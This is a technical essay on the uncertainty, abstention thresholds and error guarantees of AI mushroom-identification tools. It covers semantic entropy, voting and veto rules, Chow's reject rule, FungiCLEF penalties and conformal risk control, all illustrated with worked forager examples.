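The entropy H of the answers is zero when they all mean the same thing. If six of ten answers are "wild carrot" and four are "hemlock", H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) = 0.67, using natural logarithms. Ten answers with different meanings would give the maximum, log 10 = 2.30.

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, plus the computing needed to compare them. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, calculated that stopping as soon as a consensus emerged would use 60% fewer samples than always taking 50, without increasing errors in the majority answer.

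Semantic entropy detects errors well when a model's answers vary, but hardly at all when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error stable if 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning as the model's most probable answer. On trivia and science questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.82 to 0.92 for unstable errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for stable ones. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors but about as many stable ones, so repeated sampling missed a larger share of their errors.

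Ding found that GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. On difficult science questions with four options, at least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 20%. These percentages come from hard text questions and don't carry over to mushroom identification, but they show that even near-unanimous answers can be wrong about half the time.

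### What five queries can detect

Suppose a model calls a particular deadly mushroom edible with probability p each time someone submits the photograph, and that the answers are independent. The probability that n queries all return "edible" is pⁿ. For five queries,

0.6⁵ = 0.078, or about 8%

0.99⁵ = 0.951, or about 95%

In the first case, five queries will almost certainly produce at least one warning. In the second, the user will usually see five identical answers, and would need 230 queries to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one different answer.

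A model is likely to repeat an error when the photograph doesn't show the feature that separates two species. If the volva is underground and everything visible fits a straw mushroom, each query uses the same misleading evidence. A photograph of the base could correct the error, but querying the model again with the first photograph probably won't.

Suppose that of 100 deadly specimens, a model calls 10 edible with probability 0.6, another 10 with probability 0.99, and the rest never. If a tool queries the model once per specimen, it wrongly labels about 16 edible on average. If it asks five times and accepts "edible" only when all five answers agree, about 10 errors remain, nearly all of them stable errors from the 0.99 group. Repetition removes most of the unstable errors in the 0.6 group, but only about a third of the total.

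### Altered copies of the photograph

Small changes to the picture can reveal some errors that repetition misses. In an example from Huy and colleagues, a model called a bag a "pouch" every time it was asked about the same picture. When they added faint noise to the picture, the answers included "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". They make ten noisy copies of a picture, ask the same question about each, group the answers by meaning and measure how far apart the groups are. They don't reword the question because they found that rewording changes the answers more than altering the picture does, so the result would mostly measure sensitivity to the text.

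The method had a higher AUROC than ordinary semantic entropy for all five models on the everyday questions, for example 0.78 against 0.70 for Qwen2.5-VL. On pictures designed to mislead models, the AUROC for the same model rose from 0.54 to 0.65, which is still a weak basis for deciding whether to eat something.

Other methods compare a model's answers about a clean picture with its answers about a damaged copy. *HEDGE* (2025) covers several of these methods, and *VIHD* (2026), a method for medical images, hides some of the visual tokens from the model. If the answer stays the same without the part of the image that should determine it, the model may be relying on something else.

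Adding noise to an image or cropping it can remove evidence, so a changed answer isn't always a sign of error. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) avoided this problem by using charts, which a program can redraw in another style without changing the data. With eight queries in each case, redrawing the chart detected errors better than repeating the question on one version, raising the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.16 for three models. The most common answer was also 4.8 to 6.3 percentage points more accurate.

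Khanbayov and Kurban also worked out when agreement is enough to trust an answer. If a model's wrong answers are always spread evenly over at least three alternatives, no wrong answer can have more than a third of the probability, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If all the errors go to one alternative, no level of agreement is enough. Errors on deadly look-alikes are close to this case. When models misidentify fool's funnel, many of them answer with the miller, and altered copies of a photograph may all produce that answer.

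Training a model to agree with itself can make it less accurate. Khanbayov and Kurban trained one model using its own majority answers as labels. Agreement rose on types of chart left out of the training, but accuracy on them fell in all five runs, by 10 to 27 percentage points when they took the most common answer over eight drawings.

### Several models together

Comparing several models can expose errors that one model makes consistently but the others do not. Engineers can build an ensemble of classifiers by training the same design several times from different random starting points, then compare the results. Five versions take about five times as much computation to train and run. N'gadi and colleagues describe an alternative that needs less computation, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

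*FORUM* (2026) combined vision-language models to find which object in a picture a phrase describes. Answers were right 31% of the time when only one model supported them, 60% when two agreed and 85% when three agreed. When a model gave the same answer each time it was sampled but the other models contradicted it, that answer was right only 33.3% of the time, so disagreement between models revealed errors that repeated sampling had missed.

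The gain depends on how often models make the same errors. *FORUM* reports a correlation between errors of 0.47 for models from different families and 0.63 for models from the same family. If two models each have an error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two chatbots each call 12% of deadly specimens edible. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.4% of the specimens. With a correlation of 0.47, both would be wrong on 6.4%, and with 0.63, on 8.1%. A second opinion from another company's model would remove about half of the errors, far fewer than if the errors were independent. These correlations come from a different task, so the figure for mushrooms could be higher or lower.

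Other studies differ on how many errors models share. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's stable errors were also stable errors for a larger Llama model. Ding found much more overlap. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of cases, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. The measures differ, since Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three wrong options. Questions about look-alike mushrooms are probably closer to Ding's, because every model receives the same misleading features.

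Software can detect more disagreement if it compares species names as well as edibility verdicts. In Quesma's brown roll-rim example, the models agreed that the mushroom was edible but named different species, so a tool that compared names would have had good reason to withhold the verdict.

A second model can also check an answer without writing one of its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs the first model's answer through a second model and uses the second model's probabilities to measure how unlikely the words are. On a multiple-choice text exam, this detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty for 12 of 15 pairs of models. It takes only one pass through the second model, so it needs less computation than collecting ten new answers.

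### Majority voting and the single veto

A tool that collects several answers, from one model or many, needs a rule for combining them. Majority voting returns "edible" if most of the answers are "edible". Under a single-veto rule, one "deadly" answer blocks that verdict. The table shows how often each rule returns "edible" with five independent answers.

| Specimen | One query | Majority of five | Single veto |
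|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly, usually recognised | 40% | 32% | 1% |
| Deadly, usually missed | 60% | 68% | 8% |
| Deadly, nearly always missed | 99% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| Edible, usually recognised | 95% | 99.9% | 77% |

Majority voting makes the model's most common answer even more likely to be the final one. This helps when the model is usually right about a specimen, but it makes the false-edible error more likely when the model is usually wrong. The single veto is safer for every deadly specimen, though it does little about errors the model makes consistently.

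The veto also raises more false alarms. If each query has a probability d of calling an edible mushroom deadly, at least one of five queries will do so with probability 1 − (1 − d)⁵, which is 23% at d = 5% and 41% at d = 10%. Suppose foragers photograph 980 edible mushrooms and 20 deadly ones of a kind that the model misses 60% of the time. With d at 5%, a single query would approve about 12 deadly mushrooms and block 49 edible ones, while the veto would approve between one and two deadly mushrooms and block about 222 edible ones. The veto would therefore block about 17 more edible mushrooms for each additional deadly one it blocked.

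Most people would accept these extra false alarms to avoid a poison that can destroy the liver, but users who keep seeing warnings about edible mushrooms may start to ignore the warnings. The actual number of false alarms may also be lower. If the model calls the same 5% of edible mushrooms deadly every time and never the rest, five queries block the same 5% as one query. Adding different models would raise the number again, because each mistakes different edible mushrooms for deadly ones.

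Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, tested a similar veto on multiple-choice questions about pictures. A small detector uses a vision-language model's scores for the first token of its answer to decide whether to replace that answer with "none of the above". The test had 5,052 questions with no valid answer and 5,626 ordinary ones. Without the detector, the model correctly abstained on 55% of the unanswerable questions. At the detector's default threshold this rose to 92%, but the detector also removed 298 correct answers to ordinary questions. With a stricter limit on such losses, the model correctly abstained on 74% and lost only 8 correct answers. Moving from the stricter limit to the default therefore caught about 915 more unanswerable questions and lost 290 more correct answers, a ratio of roughly three to one.

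## Setting the threshold for abstaining

A tool with a good confidence score still needs a threshold for abstaining. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The difference is small for someone recording fungi for a nature survey but enormous for someone about to cook them.

### Chow's rule

Chow set out the basic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs c, which is somewhere in between. If the most probable species has probability p, the chance of a wrong answer is 1 − p, and so is the expected cost of answering. The tool should therefore answer only when

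1 − p < c, or p > 1 − c

With c = 0.2, one wrong answer is as bad as five abstentions, so the tool should answer only if its answer has more than an 80% chance of being correct. It doesn't need an exact probability because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule with the same error rate abstains less often. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the tool abstains at each threshold, because answers at the threshold are wrong with probability c. Suppose that lowering c slightly from 0.2 makes the tool abstain on 10 more photographs in every 1,000. About 2 of those 10 answers would have been wrong, so errors fall by about 2 per 1,000. In principle, a developer could work out the error rate without knowing the true species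 in any photograph.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and reports that a separate threshold for each class gave better results on remote-sensing images. Researchers still treat Chow's rule as the ideal, for example in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025).

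### When one error is far worse than the others

The basic rule penalizes every wrong name equally, so confusing two edible boletes counts as much as calling a death cap a grisette. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to errors with different penalties. The general principle is to abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* also traces this principle to Chow.

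For a forager, let q be the probability that the specimen is poisonous, L the loss from a false-edible error, and c the cost of abstaining. Calling the specimen edible has an expected cost of qL, so the tool should do it only if

qL < c, or q < c / L

Suppose abstaining costs the forager a meal worth $20, and wrongly calling a poisonous mushroom edible costs $1 million on average (for example, a 10% chance of a death valued at $10 million). The threshold is then 20 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000, so the tool should abstain unless there is at least a 99.998% probability that the mushroom isn't poisonous.

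People will disagree about these amounts, but the threshold stays strict across a wide range of them. A keen forager who values the meal at $100 and the loss at only $100,000 still gets a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

The threshold should not be looser just because some people ignore a refusal and eat the mushroom anyway. They get the same meal and run the same risk whether the tool answers "edible" or abstains, so they don't affect the comparison between answering and abstaining. They benefit only if the tool gives a warning that changes their minds.

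### Ten death caps in a thousand mushrooms

The models in Quesma's test misidentified 17% of death-cap photographs as an edible species. Suppose foragers photograph 1,000 specimens, 10 death caps and 990 edible ones, and a tool with this error rate calls 90% of the edible ones edible. Apart from the 17%, these numbers are invented.

Death caps called edible: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7

Edible mushrooms called edible: 990 × 0.90 = 891

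Share of "edible" answers that are death caps: 1.7 / 892.7, or about 1 in 525

A risk of 1 in 525 is roughly 95 times the threshold of 1 in 50,000. A forager who trusts an "edible" answer gains a $20 meal and takes on an expected loss of about $1,900. The keen forager shouldn't accept this risk either, since it is nearly twice the threshold of 1 in 1,000.

To meet the stricter threshold with the same mix of mushrooms, the tool could label at most about 0.18% of death caps edible. An error rate of 17% would be acceptable only if death caps made up at most about 1 in 9,400 of the specimens people photograph. A developer can't rely on that, because the share varies by season and place.

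But 1 in 525 is an average, and the rule applies to each photograph separately. The errors among the 893 "edible" answers would probably be concentrated in photographs of pale mushrooms with gills, particularly those taken from above, and be much rarer among edible species that look nothing like a deadly one. A tool that gave verdicts only on the most distinctive species might meet the threshold, but its coverage would be very low, and meeting the threshold would still have to be proved.

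### Adding up the poisonous look-alikes

The probability q covers every poisonous species the specimen could be:

q = Σ p(species k | photograph), over all poisonous species k

A tool that uses only its most probable species to decide whether to answer can badly misjudge the risk of poisoning. Suppose it assigns 30% to an edible parasol mushroom and 10% to each of seven poisonous relatives. The parasol is three times as probable as any other species, yet the specimen has a 70% chance of being poisonous. This kind of split is realistic, since the models Quesma tested on the fatal dapperling spread their answers over several related species.

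Using only the top name's probability to decide when to abstain can also make a tool too cautious. If two edible boletes have a probability of 50% each, a tool using Chow's basic rule with c = 0.2 abstains, although the cook is safe either way. A naturalist would still want to know which bolete it is.

With a threshold as low as 1 in 50,000, even tiny probabilities matter. The Danish data used in the competitions described below include 49 poisonous species. If a tool gave each of them a probability of 1 in 100,000, each would be below the threshold on its own, but together they would total about 1 in 2,000, roughly 25 times the threshold.

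Poisonous species also differ in how much harm they do, so a fuller version of the rule multiplies each probability by its own loss:

Σ p(species k | photograph) × L(species k) < c

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a mushroom is a species that causes only a stomach upset, with a loss of $500. That adds $10 to the expected cost of eating it, which is less than the value of the meal. A 0.01% chance that it is a death cap, with a loss of $1 million, adds $100, which is enough by itself to rule out an "edible" answer.

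The sum still leaves out species that aren't on the classifier's list. If there is a 1% chance that a specimen belongs to an unlisted species, and 0.3% of unlisted species are deadly (roughly the known share in North America), the risk from unlisted species alone is about 1 in 33,000, which is already too high. The estimate wrongly treats all species as equally common, but it gives an idea of how little room the threshold leaves.

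### How FungiCLEF weights the errors

FungiCLEF is a series of competitions in which teams build classifiers for fungi, mostly using Danish records. In 2023 the organisers began to penalise dangerous mistakes more heavily. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) describes a penalty of 100 for calling a poisonous specimen edible and 1 for calling an edible one poisonous. Confusing two poisonous species, or two edible ones, carries no penalty on this measure. The 2024 competition kept these weights and ranked teams by the sum of this penalty and the ordinary error rate for species names (Picek, Šulc and Matas, 2024, *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*).

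The best team in 2023 called 5.31% of poisonous specimens edible and 2.05% of edible specimens poisonous. The other three teams called between 6.73% and 15.49% of poisonous specimens edible. (One sentence in the overview swaps the two kinds of error, but its charts and the winner's results are clear.)

The four teams' scores imply that about 2.5% of the specimens were poisonous. For every 1,000 specimens, the winning model therefore made about 1.3 false-edible errors, which added 133 penalty points, and 20 false alarms, which added 20, for an average penalty of 0.153 per specimen. At these weights, it did much better than a model that called everything poisonous, which would have averaged about 0.975.

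That comparison depends on the weight of 100. If a false-edible error were weighted more than about 700 times as heavily as a false alarm, calling everything poisonous would have scored better than the winning model as submitted. In the forager's example, the ratio is 50,000. The team could have made its model more cautious if the weight had been higher, but a good FungiCLEF score doesn't show that a model is safe enough for foragers.

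The competition also provides a test of the threshold rule. A model that has to choose between "edible" and "poisonous" compares an expected cost of 100q with one of 1 − q, so it should answer "edible" only if q is below 1/101, or just under 1%. Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Say No to the Poisonous Fungi*, trained a model that treated all 49 poisonous species as one class, which does the adding up automatically. If the probability of that class exceeded a threshold, a second model chose among the poisonous species. They tried five thresholds on the validation data:

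| Threshold for calling a specimen poisonous | Cost of edible–poisonous confusions |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.258 |
| 15% | 0.237 |
| 10% | 0.204 |
| 5% | 0.184 |
| 1% | 0.123 |

The best threshold was the one closest to the theoretical value. It was also the lowest tested, so an even lower one might have done better. Without a threshold, the loss was 0.287. Adding the 1% threshold raised the share of wrong species names only from 38.1% to 39.5%.

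*Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification* (Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer, 2024) describes a different method, which won the 2024 competition. The model ranks the highest-scoring poisonous species first unless its score is far below the top score. In the paper's tests, doing this whenever the poisonous species scored at least a tenth of the top score cut the confusion cost from 0.181 to 0.076, while the share of wrong names rose from 41.0% to 41.6%.

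This method doesn't add up the scores of the poisonous species, and it is less cautious than the theory suggests. With one edible and one poisonous species, a factor of ten means that the poisonous name wins once its probability reaches about 9%, rather than 1%. Yet a factor of 20 gave slightly worse results than 10, probably because the scores weren't true probabilities. Wolf and colleagues trained the model with label smoothing, which teaches it to give every species some of the score, so a small score for a poisonous species may not mean much. Under the theory, developers should tune thresholds on real data when scores aren't true probabilities.

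In the final 2024 results, the teams traded off the two goals differently. Wolf and colleagues give these figures for the five leading teams, and lower is better in every column.

| Team | Wrong species names | Cost of edible–poisonous confusions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IES (Wolf and colleagues) | 0.311 | 0.090 | 0.401 |
| jack-etheredge | 0.244 | 0.163 | 0.407 |
| upupup (Tan, Li and colleagues) | 0.390 | 0.072 | 0.462 |
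| chirmy | 0.269 | 0.415 | 0.684 |
| TingTing1999 | 0.275 | 0.438 | 0.713 |

The team with the most wrong names had the lowest confusion cost. The official overview gives somewhat different totals for some teams, including 0.362 for the winner, but the order is the same. Since each false-edible error carries a penalty of 100, a confusion cost of 0.072 means the model made at most 0.72 such errors per 1,000 specimens.

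These scores don't reward a model for abstaining. The 2024 rules counted "unknown" as an edible answer, so a model that replied "unknown" to a death cap received the full penalty of 100, even though that reply would be fairly safe in a foraging app. Wolf and colleagues therefore had their model replace a poisonous name with "unknown" only when the entropy exceeded 7, compared with 2.5 for an edible name. With 1,604 species the entropy can't exceed about 7.4, so the model would almost never withdraw a poisonous name.

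The 2023 competition had a separate score that did set a low penalty for "unknown". The penalty was 0.1 for answering "unknown" when the species was listed, 1 for giving a listed species the wrong name, and 10 for giving an unlisted species a listed name. If a photograph certainly shows a listed species, this is Chow's rule with c = 0.1, and the model should give a name only if it is more than 90% sure. The organisers chose these penalties for biological surveys, where an expert can check a doubtful record but may never see a rare species that a model has misnamed.

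The 2024 results are the competition's latest to include a penalty for confusing poisonous and edible species. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025) reports that the competition moved to rare species that year and ranked teams by how often the right name was among their first five guesses. The winning team scored 78.9%. A list of five names is useful to an expert who will check them, but the score is the same whether the death cap comes first or fifth. LifeCLEF, which hosts the competition, had five challenges in 2026 and none on fungi (LifeCLEF, 2026). According to Picek and colleagues, the FungiTastic benchmark still uses the competition's earlier penalties, so developers can keep testing against them.

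### The case for refusing altogether

If almost no photograph can meet the threshold, a tool could refuse every question about whether a wild mushroom is edible. Advice from several public bodies tends to support this policy. France's Anses advises against eating any mushroom that an app has identified, while South Korea's Rural Development Administration and Korea Forest Service warn that using AI to judge edibility is dangerous, according to the OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification*. The Korean agencies add that only 17% of the country's native mushrooms are confirmed as edible (a figure unrelated to the 17% error rate for death caps). For most Korean species, then, even a correct name wouldn't justify an "edible" verdict.

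The health department in Victoria, Australia, advises people not to eat wild mushrooms or touch them with bare hands, and to buy mushrooms only from supermarkets or greengrocers, the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times reports. It also says no home test can separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The department hadn't yet commented on apps when the newspaper went to press. Its advice would apply just as much to someone using a field guide.

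The death-cap calculation supports refusal, at least for edibility verdicts. The tool's 891 correct "edible" answers provide meals worth about $17,800, while its 1.7 wrong ones cause an expected loss of $1.7 million. Blanket refusal is also easy to explain and doesn't depend on confidence scores that may be wrong.

People who defend selective answers are mostly thinking of other uses. Picek, Šulc and Matas point out that users of the Danish fungi app contribute their records to research. An expert can later correct a record that names the wrong brittlegill. According to Qianlong, fact-checkers in Hangzhou recommend AI for learning and for leads that people then verify, but not for decisions that affect their safety.

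Naturalists and foragers may send the same photograph. A question like "what is this?" doesn't show whether the user plans to record the mushroom or eat it, and the user may not have decided yet. A tool with a threshold set for naturalists will therefore also answer some foragers.

People also use identification apps in emergencies. Poison Control's *Plant Identification Help*, an American page for people who may have been poisoned, recommends the app PictureThis because it has scored better than most in accuracy comparisons. But Poison Control is hesitant to rely on an app alone after a possible poisoning, and also directs people to a group of volunteer experts. Similarly, Dimitrova and colleagues say that researchers are exploring mushroom apps as an aid to early triage, but that the apps can't replace an expert or a toxicology test.

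Once someone has eaten the plant, the decision is whether to get help. If the model identifies a poisonous species, that can justify urgent treatment, and a wrong identification usually leads to an unnecessary trip to hospital. But nobody should be persuaded to stay at home because the model named a harmless species. The threshold for raising an alarm can therefore be low, but the threshold for reassurance has to be extremely strict.

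### The Hong Kong crab

A 2026 case from Hong Kong shows the value of a warning. According to the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 (2026), the mother of a woman named Yang found a small crab among cuttlefish she had bought at a market in Sham Shui Po. She took it for an ordinary crab, stir-fried it and saved it for her daughter. Yang knew most edible crabs but didn't recognise this one, so she asked an AI tool, which identified it as 红斑斗蟹, a red-spotted species that carries tetrodotoxin. Cooking doesn't destroy this nerve poison, which is also found in pufferfish. Yang worried that the crab's juices had contaminated the rest of the food, so she threw out the whole dish and washed the tableware thoroughly.

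Neither this report nor the state broadcaster CCTV's account mentions an expert who checked the identification. The tool may have been wrong, but throwing the dish away was still sensible. With the same illustrative costs, a $20 dish isn't worth eating if the chance of a deadly crab is above 1 in 50,000. Even if only one in a thousand of the tool's warnings were right, she would have had enough reason to discard it.

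Qianlong contrasts Yang's escape with the case of the Zhejiang man, who got a false "non-toxic" answer that led to acute kidney failure and muscle breakdown. A tool needs to be far more accurate to justify eating food than to justify throwing it away.

The case doesn't prove that Yang needed AI, though. CCTV's report advises people never to eat seafood they don't recognise, and that rule would also have protected her. The tool helped only if she would otherwise have eaten the crab, which is quite possible, since her mother had cooked and served it. If the tool had named a harmless species, it might have removed the doubt that made her ask.

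### A name without a verdict

One possible compromise is for the model to name the species but abstain on whether it is edible. Naturalists would lose almost nothing, and abstaining would prevent errors that arise after a correct identification, such as a claim that cooking makes a death cap safe.

For a forager, most of the danger comes from the wrong name, because someone whose death cap is identified as a "grisette" can find out in seconds that people eat grisettes. In the earlier example, the same 1.7 death caps would still be given the names of edible species. These would count as false-edible errors, and the risk would remain 1 in 525.

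A tool that refused all verdicts would also withhold useful warnings. Yang had never seen the crab before, so its name alone might have meant nothing to her. A better rule would let the tool say that a species is poisonous but never that it is edible.

This one-sided version also has a problem, because users would soon notice that poisonous species come with a warning and might take a name without one as approval. If the tool warns only when its top name is poisonous, the names without warnings are the same answers it would otherwise have labelled "edible", with the same error rate. The developer could put a general caution on every answer, but that wouldn't help a user tell a risky specimen from a safe one, and how people respond to such cautions would need to be tested in experiments.

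To protect foragers, the tool has to apply the threshold to the name as well. If the combined probability of deadly species is above the threshold, it could withhold the edible name and reply "possibly an *Amanita*, a group that includes deadly species". With a threshold of 1 in 50,000, this would probably happen for most pale, gilled mushrooms. Naturalists would lose some detail, but the tool could still show them a list of candidates with the deadly ones at the top.

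No current score is likely to be accurate at probabilities as small as 1 in 50,000, so a developer might do better to store the known deadly look-alikes of each edible species and show them whenever the model suggests that species. A user whose mushroom was identified as "the miller" would then see fool's funnel beside it, whatever score the model had given fool's funnel. This would help with confusions that mycologists already know about, but it would help less when a chatbot mistakes a brown roll-rim for a shiitake, because a list compiled from human mistakes may well not include that pair.

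## How far an error rate can be guaranteed

A developer who has chosen a threshold still has to show that the tool's error rate stays below the target. Several statistical methods exist for this. Each uses a confidence score and a set of photographs of known species to calculate an upper limit on the error rate, and works with any model that produces such a score. All of them assume that future photographs will resemble those in the set, and none can guarantee a very low error rate from a small set.

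### The risk–coverage curve

Much of the theory comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They describe a selective tool as two functions. One names a species for a photograph x, and the other, g(x), equals 1 if the tool answers and 0 if it abstains. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong name and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over all the photographs users might send, then

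coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Selective risk is the error rate among the photographs a tool answers, excluding those on which it abstains. If a tool answers 60 photographs out of 100 and gets 3 of them wrong, its selective risk is 3 out of 60, or 5%.

The table ranks ten hypothetical answers by confidence score. Each row shows what happens if the tool sets its threshold at that score and gives only the answers in that row and above.

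| Confidence score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.94 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.86 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.81 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.74 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.62 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.55 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.41 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

A graph of the last two columns is a risk–coverage curve. This one stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% at the first error, falls gradually to 14%, and ends at 30%, the error rate of a tool that never abstains. With thousands of answers, the jumps almost disappear, and a good confidence score gives a curve that rises fairly steadily with coverage, while a useless score gives a roughly flat line.

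Any tool can reach zero risk by abstaining on everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked how much coverage a tool can keep if it must never be wrong, assuming that some rule in a known family always gives the right answer. The best strategy is to answer only when every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. If the family is finite, the share of abstentions shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. Infinite families have no such guarantee. Even for rules that separate two classes with a straight line, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case in which the tool has to abstain every time. Mushroom photographs are harder still, because no rule can always be right when soil hides the volva.

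### A threshold with an error bound

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allow some errors. The developer chooses a target for the selective risk and a small probability, δ, of missing it. Their algorithm then needs a trained classifier, a confidence score and m photographs of known species, and works as follows:

1. Rank the photographs by confidence score and put the threshold in the middle.
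2. Count the answers above the threshold, n, and the errors among them, e.
3. Calculate an upper bound, b, on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold so that the tool answers more. Otherwise raise it. Repeat from step 2, halving the search range each time, for k = log₂ m rounds (rounded up).

The bound b is the error rate at which e or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ/k:

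Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, summing over j from 0 to e

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs, a target error rate of 3% and a δ of 5%. The search takes 10 rounds, so δ is split into 0.5% per round. The first threshold accepts 500 answers, 3 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 0.6%, and the upper bound is about 2.2%. Because the bound is below 3%, the algorithm lowers the threshold and accepts 750 answers, 20 of them wrong. The observed rate of 2.7% still meets the target, but the bound is now 4.6%, so the algorithm raises the threshold again.

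Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, using about 5,000 pictures to set the threshold. Their classifier was 93.5% accurate. With a target of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, it answered 78.6% of new pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the much larger ImageNet collection, they guaranteed a 2% error rate at almost 60% coverage. That guarantee would be much less useful to a forager, because they counted an answer as right if the true name was among the model's first five guesses.

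The guarantee means that if many developers each drew their own 1,000 photographs and ran the algorithm, the selective risk would exceed the calculated bound for fewer than 5% of them. The bound applies to the average risk over all the answers a tool gives, not to any single answer. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the tool answers often. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that earlier methods maximised or reported coverage, but didn't guarantee a minimum coverage together with a maximum selective risk. If the confidence score ranks answers badly, the final bound may also be well above the target.

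Developers can get a tighter bound by choosing the threshold on one set of photographs and testing only that threshold on another. Because they test only one threshold, they can use all of δ in the calculation. In the example above, 3 errors in 500 answers would give a bound of about 1.5% instead of 2.2%. However, developers need more photographs and get only one attempt. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses this approach for AI-written mathematics, and only 12 of its 20 ways of dividing the data produced a threshold that passed.

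That guarantee also applies only to the complete system as tested. For a mushroom app, this would include the image model, how the app crops pictures, the wording of any question it sends to a chatbot, and the threshold. If the provider updates the model, the developer has to run the test again.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible species instead of one name. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s, according to Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. The usual version works like this, with invented numbers and far fewer photographs than a real app would need:

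1. Take 19 photographs of known species that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each one, subtract the classifier's score for the true species from 1. The result is large when the classifier gave the true species a low score.
3. Rank the 19 results from smallest to largest. For sets that contain the true species 90% of the time, take the result in position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Suppose it is 0.88.
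4. For a new photograph, include every species whose result is at most 0.88, which means every species with a score of at least 0.12.

If the classifier gives a new photograph 0.55 for straw mushroom, 0.25 for death cap, 0.13 for grisette and 0.04 for field mushroom, the set contains the first three. The death cap is deadly, so a cautious app would abstain from calling the mushroom edible.

The method works if the new photograph was chosen in the same way as the other 19. The result for its true species is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to twentieth. In 18 of those 20 positions it is no larger than the cutoff, so the set has a 90% probability of containing the true species. This holds even if the classifier's scores are inaccurate, though a poor classifier will produce larger sets. The formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new photographs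 would not change their probabilities.

Conformal guarantees also average over the choice of calibration photographs, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so an individual developer's sets can fall short of the guaranteed rate. With 19 photographs, there is about an 8% chance that the resulting sets contain the true species less than 80% of the time. Using more photographs reduces this chance.

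The 90% applies to all sets together, so the error rate can be higher among the sets an app acts on. Suppose an app answers only when every species in the set is edible. If 100 of 1,000 sets omit the true species, and all 100 are among the 400 sets with only edible species, a quarter of the sets the app acts on would be wrong. Ortiz makes the related criticism that a conformal guarantee doesn't show whether a particular picture contains enough evidence. Ortiz would cap a model's confidence at the level the visible evidence can support, but has not yet built a system that does so.

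### Bounding the false-edible rate

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced, lets the developer choose a loss to use in place of "the set omits the true species". The loss must have a maximum, B, and must never increase when the tool becomes more cautious. The false-edible rate meets both conditions because its loss is 1 if the tool calls a poisonous specimen edible and 0 otherwise, and a stricter threshold can only withdraw "edible" answers.

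The developer collects n poisonous specimens and picks the least strict threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable rate. With B = 1, this becomes (errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α. For 999 poisonous specimens and an α of 1%, the tool may call at most 9 of them edible. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next specimen is an error.

In return, the false-edible rate is at most 1% on average, provided that future poisonous specimens are exchangeable with the 999. A developer could also vary the loss by species, using 1 for a death cap and 0.0005 for a species that causes only a stomach upset, which is the same ratio as the $1 million and $500 in the earlier example.

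Selective risk does not qualify as a loss for this method, because it can fall when a tool answers more often. In the ten-answer table, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.74 reduces it from 25% to 14%. A developer with a target of 15% might choose 0.74 only because three right answers happened to follow the first error. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their algorithm can miss the target by almost any amount when the loss goes up and down as the threshold changes.

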